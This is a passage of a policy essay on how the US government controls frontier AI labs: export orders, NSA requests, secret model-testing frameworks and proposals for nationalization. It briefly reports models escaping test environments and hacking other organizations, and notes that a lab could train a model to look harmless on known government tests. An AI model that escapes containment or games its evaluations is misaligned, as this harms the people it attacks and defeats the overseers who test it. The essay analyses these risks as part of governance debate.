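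Open-weight models avoid this problem. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend them as a hedge, and the models have become quite capable. In July 2026, British and American government testers had the Chinese model Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten tries, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. On a harder test of exploiting browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models managed on about 20 of 41 tasks. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so these numbers measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer would get.

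A country that relied on Kimi K3 would therefore give up some defensive ability but have a model that no foreign government could withdraw. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so if the United States makes its own models look unreliable, allies have a reason to use China's, which is the opposite of what the entente strategy is supposed to achieve.

Woodward and Rogoyski also suggest that countries pool resources regionally, train and keep skilled people, and negotiate guarantees of access. They add that most successful intrusions still exploit ordinary weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. Fixing these would probably help a hospital or a water company more right now than access to Mythos.

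### What the order means for a coalition of democracies

The order made the benefits promised by the entente strategy look unreliable. On June 17, Anthropic could not legally give its best models to any G7 government except the American one. At a private lunch that day, Amodei told the G7 leaders that democracies should cooperate on "structured access" to frontier models and exclude China, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). He also urged them to "resist the temptation to splinter" (The Bridge Chronicle's *Anthropic, Google DeepMind CEOs Call for US-Led AI Alliance at G7 Summit*).

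Washington doesn't seem to have been targeting allies. American customers lost the models too, and access to Fable 5 returned everywhere at once. But the process gave hardly any weight to allies' interests. The State Department, which would normally represent those interests, didn't have to be consulted. There was talk of trusted partners at the summit, but the first partners to regain access to Mythos, nine days later, were all American.

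A coalition can survive one dominant member if that member accepts rules on how it uses its position. No such rules existed for AI in June 2026. An agreement could require advance notice and published criteria, or let named defenders in allied countries keep their access while the United States investigates a problem. Brookings made a similar point about the lab executives' proposal for common standards, saying G7 leaders should accept it only if governments and civil society took part and the results were enforceable.

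Allies could use their importance to the chip supply chain to bargain for guaranteed access to models. Until they have that guarantee, calling the arrangement a "coalition" overstates it, because allies are customers of American companies and a single American official can cut off their access by letter.

AI labs can also withhold models from US allies themselves. In September, two months after the June controls ended, Anthropic reportedly declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute pre-release access to Mythos 5.1, although it gave access to similar American organizations (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

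## Informal government requests over hacking and code-breaking abilities

The June order was unusual because officials put it in writing. The American government also makes private requests of AI labs without a contract or legal order. The requests that have become public mostly concern hacking and code-breaking, abilities that a spy agency would want for itself.

### The limited release of Mythos

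In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its new Mythos model was very good at finding security flaws in software, and strictly limited who could use it. It gave the first version, Mythos Preview, to selected organizations as part of an effort to help governments and companies fix the flaws the model had found. When Anthropic wanted to give more organizations access, the White House objected, according to the Denver newspaper Westword. The objection was an early sign that officials expected a say in who could use the model, although no law gave the White House one.

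Anthropic itself decided to hold Mythos back, which is a good example of a lab controlling its releases (premise 2). But by publicly explaining why, Anthropic also showed how useful the model would be to an intelligence agency.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, was soon using Mythos despite the blacklisting. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the military was using more of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that those tools endangered national security.

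Anthropic also placed about six engineers inside the NSA to customize Mythos and guide its use in offensive cyber operations, according to a *Financial Times* report that TechSpot summarized. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would help the agency get into networks in countries such as China or Iran, according to Security Affairs' *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*. It is unclear whether the engineers helped with live operations. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's platform partners already allowed offensive cyber work, so the arrangement probably didn't need a new exception. The spring's dispute strangely left the blacklisted Anthropic with staff inside the NSA, while OpenAI, which had signed with the Pentagon, had an assurance that the agency wouldn't use its service without a new agreement.

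The White House also wanted to talk about Mythos. Anthropic discussed protecting critical infrastructure with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and its employees met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Anthropic-White House tensions ease, but AI firm still labeled a security 'risk'* (Sunil, 2026) cites a Reuters report that these discussions helped Trump's team write its June 2 executive order on AI. Anthropic therefore helped design the reviews that its own models would go through.

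On his first day in office, Trump set out to free AI from government constraints. By early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that his staff were preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's Mythos model probably sped up this change more than it caused it, since a source told Axios for *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) that officials were working on a framework for testing the government's own AI systems before Mythos was released.

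### The confidential framework of August 2026

The June 2 order left officials to decide how its voluntary 30-day reviews would work. They had new reasons to hurry that summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that a handful of their models had escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations. Meta disclosed a similar incident in early August (Nolan, 2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sent edits to a draft of the White House framework for testing AI models in late July. On August 3 the White House announced that the framework was finished but wouldn't say what it contained or who had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish it but would host a public event to promote it (Semafor, *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). In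 September the framework was still secret (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

There is a decent case for some of this secrecy, because a lab that knows exactly which hacking tasks the government will set can train its model to look harmless on them. A Semafor columnist also thought the reviews would mainly give the government advance notice of what was coming, which could help it with cyberattack and cyberdefense, and that any government would want to keep such information private. He doubted that officials had much to hide yet, since nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

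But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the rules, as schools do with exams. Outsiders don't know what counts as failing, who decides, or whether a lab can appeal. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, said the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". Smaller developers complain that they can't easily prepare for a review they know nothing about. The largest labs, by contrast, helped to edit the rules. National champions typically get this kind of advantage, and these companies got it without asking for a subsidy or a contract.

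On the day of the August meeting, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to the administration about its "unfocused, ad hoc approach" to AI. They cited the June order against Anthropic and a separate request that OpenAI limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. They asked how officials judge that a model is a security risk, which agencies decide, and what a company can do if it disagrees. They also warned that customers would switch to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice. In *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, Gioino (2026) also quotes Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown's CSET, who thinks customers choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, but agrees that the administration's unpredictability makes the problem worse.

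The letter came from five members of the opposition party, so it is weak evidence of what Congress as a whole thinks. But OpenAI and Anthropic were also unhappy with what they saw as inconsistent safety reviews, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026).

The testing may also have become less independent. In November PBS News (2026) carried an Associated Press report that a White House office had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center to report to it informally. Officials who answer to the president's staff could find it harder to give them politically unwelcome findings about whether a model is safe.

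### The request to pause cryptography research

The most far-reaching request concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments, messages and state secrets private. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster in this field than expected. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs had not broken the encryption in general use, but that their progress alarmed the agency. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

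On December 3, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Sources told Reuters that both companies and Google had complied. They said Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every lab had paused. On December 8, the NSA described its work with AI companies against foreign spying but did not say whether it had made the request, as DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*.

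In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the two labs said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The labs said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They also said the discoveries posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer federal standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The labs plan to move their own systems to quantum-resistant encryption by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

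In the statement, the companies neither announced nor denied a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also defended the research on the grounds that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act, and cited an argument that slowing the research would not stop adversaries. They would have had little reason to include that argument if they had fully agreed with a pause.

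The NSA may want more than a pause. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, describes proposed rules that the agency has shared with the labs. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking results. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. If the government requires clearances, the requirement would be its strictest limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when it tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and eventually failed.

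Sam Altman supported the government's role, telling a podcast that encryption was a special case and that officials had "correctly" decided they should determine "who sees what when". But clearances would cause problems for the labs' many foreign researchers. One of Reuters' sources said the government could classify some non-American cryptographers' work and then forbid them to read it.

### Whether slowing the research helps

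The labs cited an argument by Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) distinguishes caution about disclosing discoveries from slowing discovery itself. She supports caution about disclosure, arguing that the labs should coordinate with security agencies before publishing results that could endanger systems in use, so that the systems' owners have time to work out the implications and protect themselves.

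Goldwasser opposes slowing the research for two reasons. First, people trust a code because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, so less research would give them less reason to trust it. Second, nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, made the second point more bluntly when he told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

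A pause could still be worthwhile if it lasted long enough for defenders to change their systems and rivals were far enough behind, but neither condition looks secure. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, Anthropic has given up about two thirds of the American lead in this one field, or a little under a third if the lead is seven months, as Epoch AI estimates. Even two of the world's most capable technology companies need until 2027 to change their encryption, and hospitals and town councils will presumably take longer.

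The fear of theft is a better reason for restraint, because a rival can't steal a result that nobody has produced. But it supports the small team more than the full pause, since a small team can keep looking for weaknesses while fewer people know enough to leak them.

A long pause would also conflict with safety testing. Anthropic and OpenAI test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. A lab that stopped all such work could release a model without knowing whether customers could use it to break codes, which is what the NSA wants to prevent.

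### Attack and defense in one agency

The NSA protects the government's most sensitive systems and also breaks into other countries' systems, and these two jobs can require opposite decisions about the same discovery.

The NSA both protects American computer systems and spies on foreign ones, so it can have reasons to disclose a software flaw and reasons to keep it secret. Suppose a lab tells the agency about a flaw in a popular program that both American hospitals and a hostile army use. Warning everyone would let the hospitals fix the flaw, but the army would fix it too. If the NSA told nobody, it could use the flaw to break into the army's systems, but the hospitals would remain exposed to any criminal who also discovered it.

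In the cryptography case, the NSA seems to have put defense first. On December 2 it publicly urged an immediate move to stronger encryption for national security systems, sooner than even the companies had expected. Foreign governments could read the warning too, so it probably made the NSA's code-breaking harder. But the proposals for clearances and a first look would also serve an agency that wanted to use new discoveries before anyone else knew about them. Combined with clearances, a first look could work as an informal veto, since researchers may not publish classified results.

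In 2017, the White House published a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Several agencies make the decision together, and the NSA provides the secretariat. Officials designed the procedure mainly for software and hardware flaws, so it is an awkward fit for a mathematical discovery that affects many products at once.

Outsiders would normally provide another check. Independent researchers who find a flaw usually give the manufacturer some time to repair it and then publish, which lets other experts judge how serious it was. No one outside the labs and the government can do that here. The Rupture Brief, a small news site, points out that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in one notice and, in another issued the same day, joined two other federal bodies in finding no immediate and widespread threat (*Anthropic and OpenAI Say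 the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*, 2026). Both could be true if the danger is serious but some way off. Without access to the findings, a bank deciding how quickly to replace its systems has to rely on the agency's assessment.

### Why labs agree to requests

A lab may agree to a request because it shares the government's worry. No responsible company wants to help criminals read people's bank records, and the NSA knows more than any lab about how states would use a code-breaking tool. VandeHei calls the government's handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking" and argues that no federal agency other than the NSA has the skills and staff to test the strongest models.

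The labs also know from the June order what officials can do if a lab refuses a request. In this respect, the requests resemble the "administrative guidance" of Japan's postwar ministries.

An informal request is harder to challenge than an order. In its San Francisco court case, Anthropic could point to public posts and an official memo. If an official makes a request by phone and the company agrees, there may be no decision for a judge to review. Customers and shareholders may never learn about the call.

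VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't name the models, so it is hard to tell how often the government has overruled a lab and how often the lab would have waited anyway.

The cryptography request also went further than the Pentagon dispute or the June order, which concerned how customers could use finished models and who could access them. Officials reportedly asked the labs to stop doing research, so the state was influencing their pace (premise 1). Amodei also wanted a slower pace, but under rules that outsiders could see and that applied to his competitors too.

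## Proposals for the state to own, direct or license the leading labs

Officials have no clear legal right to enforce an informal request to a privately owned lab. Several proposals would give the state firmer control, from requiring a licence for each new model to having a government project take over the labs' work. The table lists them roughly from least to most state control, though a large block of voting shares could give officials more power than soft nationalization does.

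| Proposal | Who would own the lab | What would change hands | Who would decide a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing and government evaluators | Its present shareholders | Only the power to approve or block models | A federal regulator |
| Public equity stakes | Private shareholders and a public fund | Shares, perhaps with votes and board seats | The lab, unless the fund has enough votes to overrule it |
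| Soft nationalization | Its present shareholders | Particular decisions, one at a time | The lab, until officials object |
| Takeover after a market failure | The federal government | Whole companies | A public agency |
| Joint project among allies | Governments and companies together | The largest training runs and the computing power for them | The partners jointly |
| Single state-run project | The government, or firms working under its direction | Frontier research, with its staff and computing power | The project's leaders, under the president or a board |

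### Licences and government evaluators

No federal law yet requires labs to get approval before releasing a model. Trump's executive order of June 2 only encourages them to give the government access 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In September, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

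The companies have since agreed with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to hire outside auditors and form teams to monitor model safety by December 31, and to adopt minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Stan also reports, in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), that the task force had already told labs in October to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, negotiated against Anthropic for the Pentagon, so Anthropic has reason to take the task force's voluntary requests seriously.

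Three proposals in Congress would put oversight into law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing and how much the government can require:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Independent organizations would check the models.
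- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. It also relies on independent organizations for the testing.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before internal use as well as before release, against standards the government sets.

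A licence that covers only releases would let a lab keep a dangerous model to itself and use it to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act would close that gap. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The Act would shift much more power to the state than a release licence would, because the state would share control over the pace of research.

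The act might come too late to matter. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed the act in January 2027, they would apply from July 2028. In January 2026, Amodei thought AI might build its own successor within one or two years, which would be before those measures applied.

Licensing would still give labs some protection they lacked in June 2026, when a single letter took Anthropic's models offline. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promises due process along with the new penalties and emergency powers in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors would also let states adopt stronger rules. In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would instead override state AI laws while letting Washington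 block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Under that bill, states could not step in if federal officials were lenient with a favored lab.

### Public shareholdings

On June 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a bill to impose a one-time tax on the largest AI companies of 50% of their stock, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, and Americans would get dividends, votes and seats on the companies' boards. Three days later, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. The Cato Institute estimated that his administration already held stakes in about 20 companies.

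OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately pitching a government stake for months. By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company, according to *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026). Kalash suggests that a company might welcome this as political insurance, since giving up a few percent could cost it less than punitive regulation or a forced break-up.

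A 5% nonvoting stake would give the public some of the profits but no say over model releases. Even a public fund with half the ordinary shares might not control Anthropic. The cofounders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so half of the remaining votes would give the fund about 25% of the total, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would still elect most of the board. Congress would have to override these arrangements to give the fund control.

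A "golden share" can give a government a lot of power over a company without majority ownership, because it carries a veto over certain decisions. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that the Trump administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A golden share in an AI lab could let the government veto model releases.

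Shares also give the government a financial interest in the company it regulates. Suppose the government held 5% of a lab worth $1 trillion. If regulators blocked a release and the share price fell by a tenth, the public fund would lose $5 billion. Kalash would put the shares in a fund separate from the departments that regulate or buy AI, and cap or suspend the voting rights. He would also rule out automatic rescues and exemptions from antitrust or liability law. These rules would reduce the conflict of interest but also remove most of the control that Sanders wants the public to have.

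### Soft nationalization, power by power

Soft nationalization means growing government control of private labs through many powers short of ownership. It appeals to officials because they usually want to influence particular decisions, such as who can use a model with strong hacking abilities, and they can do that without buying the company. The next table lists the main powers and which of them the American government had used on a lab by December 2026.

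| Power | What it can include | Used on a lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Required reports, tests, officials inside the lab | Yes, mostly by agreement. CAISI and the NSA test unreleased models. |
| Management | Board seats, approval of executives | No |
| Government work | Contracts, joint projects, exclusion from contracts | Yes. Several labs have contracts, and the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. |
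| Limits on research | Approval of training runs, bans on some work | By request. Labs reportedly paused cryptography research for the NSA. |
| Limits on customers | Licences, lists of approved users | Yes. Anthropic needed a licence for foreign users in June. |
| Limits on uses | Bans on particular applications | No. The Pentagon pressed labs to drop limits of their own. |
| Computing power | Caps, priority orders, seizure of chips | Only on Chinese labs, through export controls |
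| Staff | Security clearances, travel limits, conscription | In part. The June order kept Anthropic's foreign employees away from two models. |
| Information | Classification, a first look at results | In part. Labs consulted officials on what to disclose about cryptography. |
| Protection against theft | Required security for buildings and model weights | For classified work. Anthropic needed a facility clearance. |
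| Safeguards in models | Containment, off switches, human oversight | Yes. Anthropic had to improve Fable 5's safeguards to get it back online. |
| Shares | Minority stakes, golden shares, full purchase | No, though officials have discussed stakes |
| Special taxes | A tax on AI profits, a cap on returns | No |

American officials have mostly used powers over who may see or use a model, and have left the labs' ownership and management alone. Several entries in the table depend on agreements that a lab could in principle end, and the June order lasted only 18 days. But officials have already tried or proposed most of the measures in the table, so they could go further without many new ideas.

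The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts an escalation in three stages. The government first learns what the labs are doing through reports and tests. It then requires permission for some training runs and releases. In the third stage, the labs take on classified work and give the government priority in a crisis. A full takeover becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis strikes.

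Events in 2026 didn't follow the stages in order. By June, Anthropic had engineers working inside the NSA, a third-stage development, while the first-stage reviews were still voluntary. The stages are useful for judging how deeply the government is involved, but they are a poor guide to the order and timing of each step.

The article also lists four events that could push Washington further: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on a lab, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Two of these have arguably happened, since Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release and the Pentagon depended on Claude in early 2026. The Pentagon responded by finding other suppliers, which suggests that competition between labs makes a takeover less tempting. Officials wouldn't have that alternative if one lab pulled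 far ahead.

China's government has less reason to seize its labs because it already has more ways to steer them, including data rules, mandatory model registration and control over computing power. The Cairo Review argues that a blunt takeover could drive away the researchers and slow the work that made the labs valuable. Ownership is a poor measure of state control, since a privately owned Chinese lab can have less freedom than Anthropic to refuse officials.

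### Taking over the labs after a crash

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the state should take over both companies if investors give up on them. They doubt that the companies can stay profitable, because their models are expensive to train and lose value within months, and open competitors that are only slightly behind give away similar models. A company in that position could collapse even if it were very useful to the public.

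Schneier and Sanders would split each AI company in two. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and the data centers would become utilities, like local water or power companies. Researchers would be paid under civil service rules, and those who objected could leave. The labs would train models according to their cost and benefit to the public, and would stop trying to replace people with artificial general intelligence. The plan would probably slow development if it worked, though its main purpose isn't safety from powerful AI.

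Anthropic looks unlikely to meet the condition after its recent share sale. OpenAI may be in a weaker position. Its documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, according to a report by The Information that Lichtenberg cites.

A crash would make the labs cheap to buy, but the government would still have to keep their staff on much lower pay. The plan also depends on good oversight by Congress, but a federal agency normally answers to the president too. If Anthropic had been an agency, the administration that blacklisted it would have had far more say over Claude. Schneier and Sanders want AI that follows "democratic values" but don't explain how to stop a president from deciding what those values are.

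### A joint project among allies

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed that the United States, its allies and the leading companies train frontier models together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses the F-35 fighter program as a model. The United States led that program with Lockheed Martin, while allies such as Britain and Canada paid part of the cost and got access according to their contributions. The AI project would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot worked, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects.

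Belfield ranks this allied project against private labs and a project run by one country on seven criteria. He puts the allied project first on five: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race with rivals, and resistance to misuse. The national project ranks first on security against theft but last on peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, because other countries would fear it and one government would control it. Private labs rank last on legitimacy, security and safety, and first only on feasibility, where the allied project ranks last.

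These rankings are Belfield's judgments, offered as a contribution to an open debate. His reasoning is strongest on misuse. If several governments share control, one can object when another wants to use the system against its own citizens. He also describes chips that would start a large training run only after every partner had approved it cryptographically, which would give each a veto.

Besides money, allies would bring equipment and chips, made by Dutch and Taiwanese companies, that the project would need and the United States would struggle to replace. In theory, they could use these resources to build a rival project if Washington shut them out. Belfield thinks the threat has some value but doubts the allies would carry it out, partly because those in East Asia rely on American protection.

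The main practical problem is that a project like the F-35 could repeat that program's notorious delays and rising costs. Delays would matter more for a frontier model, which can fall behind in months, than for a fighter, which an air force can still use if it arrives years late. After the June order cut off allied governments along with everyone else, they would also need a very firm guarantee before letting Washington lead a project that replaced their own.

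### A single state-run project

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the American government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compared it to the Manhattan Project. He thought private startups couldn't be trusted to protect or control superintelligence, and that officials would act once they saw what it meant for national security. He thought the labs might join through defense contracts or nominally voluntary agreements rather than being formally seized.

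In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China gave the idea some official support by calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. As of December 2026 no such project exists. Officials have moved in the direction Aschenbrenner expected, but one dispute at a time and without merging the labs.

Some researchers have considered how to make such a project less dangerous if it happens. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, using prepared questions with room to follow up. The report takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development. It proposes seven features:

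1. Fast reporting. Technical staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Employees who disagree with a decision have a protected way to challenge it.
2. Rules for pausing. Any technical employee can stop a training run for a short time, and longer pauses need senior approval. Before each new stage, staff have to present evidence that it is safe to go on.
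3. A board. Civilian technical experts, with powers granted by Congress, approve larger training runs and new internal uses of models.
4. Audits and risk monitoring. One team checks whether the safety measures work. Another estimates the chance of a catastrophe.
5. A geopolitics division. It follows rivals' progress and plans for crises such as a stolen model, a military threat or an attempted power grab inside the project.
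6. A verification project. Researchers develop ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI.
7. A plan for automated research. The board sets limits on how far AI may speed up AI research and what systems it may control.

Several features copy practices from other dangerous work. Toyota, for example, lets any worker stop the production line by pulling a cord. Urgent warnings are modeled on an American intelligence system that, within a year of its launch, cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from more than nine hours to under an hour. These precedents make the features plausible, but nobody has tested the features on a project like this, and expert interviews can't show whether they would work.

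A single project would have one real advantage over competing labs, because it could set one threshold for stopping without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. Hastings-Woodhouse expects pauses to be necessary, since nobody yet knows how to make a complete safety case for much more advanced models. A government that had founded the project to beat China would find those pauses hard to accept, however good the rules were. Most of the features don't require a state project. Private labs could adopt the reporting rules, audits and power to pause, and the September accord already includes weaker versions of the audits and the board.

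The report leaves aside the danger that the project would concentrate power. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, consider that danger the main reason to be wary. In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?*, they argue that merging the labs would reduce racing within the West but might intensify the race with China, and that the effect on security is uncertain. The clearest effect would be to remove the checks that rival labs and a separate government now place on each other. They tentatively lean against a merger.

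In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt, Barnett and Scher compare a national American project with the present system of lightly regulated private labs. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both. In their view, a national project lowers the risk of misuse by terrorists and other outsiders from high to low, because fewer people can get the models, but raises the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule from medium to high.

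Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state race to superintelligence defeats itself. People who favor racing usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival that is about to lose has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the leader first. Racing also leaves less time to learn how to control the system. Even if the leader avoids war and keeps control, a few officials would hold power that no court, legislature or army could check, so winning the race could end a country's democracy.

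The first step is less certain than the others. A rival might not realize how close the leader was, or might decide that a nuclear-armed country was too dangerous to attack. But a project the size of Aschenbrenner's would be hard to hide, and China could infer its purpose if it were called a Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would do better to cooperate if they could trust each other, which is again a stag hunt. This makes the verification project look like the most valuable of Hastings-Woodhouse's seven features, because the United States could work on it without merging any labs.

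### What makes a lab hard to seize

Price is the first obstacle to state ownership. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, and by mid-2026 people were talking about trillion-dollar values for OpenAI and Anthropic. Buying one lab for $1 trillion would cost five times the $200 billion research portfolio that Congress oversees. The president probably couldn't seize a lab without Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because Congress hadn't authorized it.

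The staff could also leave. Former lab engineer jhallard notes that California lets researchers move freely between competitors, and that many of the most important researchers are already rich and care more about the mission and interesting problems than about another million dollars. A government that imposed unwelcome work would have trouble keeping them with money or threats.

Much of what a lab's researchers know isn't written down. According to jhallard, labs have no fixed recipe for a frontier model. Researchers make important choices under time pressure, partly by instinct, and sometimes can't explain why an experiment worked. This knowledge is hard to buy. Meta hired star researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but by early 2026 it still hadn't rejoined the leading labs. A government that took a lab's computers and model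 weights would get a system that might be out of date within a few months.

These obstacles may not last. AI already does most of the programming at Anthropic. If it does more of the research too, more of a lab's ability will lie in its models and computers, which the government can seize. Merging all the labs would also leave researchers with no American competitor to join, though they could still retire or go abroad.

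A lab's staff and their unwritten knowledge protect it mainly from a government that wants it to stay in the lead. A government that only wanted to shut down a dangerous project wouldn't need the researchers' help, because it could cut the power to the project's data centers. Officials frightened enough to do that might also worry much less about what it would cost.

### The free-market case

The R Street Institute rejects every form of nationalization, including minority government stakes. It argues that nobody knows which AI products or companies will succeed, so the public does best when many firms can try and fail. Some of today's leading labs were unknown a few years ago. Once the government owns shares or approves products, officials have to choose which companies and methods to support, and companies put more effort into pleasing them.

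The institute cites Alfred Kahn, an economist who in the late 1970s ran the American agency that set airline routes and fares. Kahn warned that regulators come to see the health of existing companies as part of their job. He found the airline agency so close to the industry that he helped abolish it. AI already shows signs of the same problem, since the largest labs helped edit a White House testing framework that smaller developers couldn't read.

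The institute also worries that, as people increasingly learn about the world through AI, an official with power over a lab could press it to change what its models say about politics. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, raised a similar objection to Sanders's bill, warning of a "corporate-government fusion". The Anthropic case gives this argument some weight. A federal judge found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, even without owning any of its shares.

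Competition is better at correcting poor products than at preventing the harms that licensing is meant to address. Customers can leave a company that sells a bad spreadsheet program, but if a company's model helps someone build a biological weapon, the victims may never have been its customers, and the company may be unable to pay for the damage. A lab that spends months on safety can also lose sales to one that doesn't. Under these conditions, markets tend to produce too little caution, even when they produce very useful software.

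The institute accepts general regulations and broad taxes as alternatives, so it mainly objects to giving officials discretion over particular companies. By that standard, a published safety test that every lab must pass is much easier to defend than a golden share or a confidential review. The SAFE AI Act falls in between, because its standards would apply to every frontier lab, but the commerce secretary would have to judge when a model was dangerous enough to stop.

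## How state control changes the argument for a safety-focused leader

Licences, public shareholdings and private requests all move decisions from a lab to officials. The safety argument for a lab's lead depends on the lab making those decisions itself, so the argument weakens as the state takes over more of them. It weakens less if officials can only block what the lab wants to do, because the lab can still be more careful than the government requires. Officials who can give the lab orders can also make it less careful.

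### The five premises under state control

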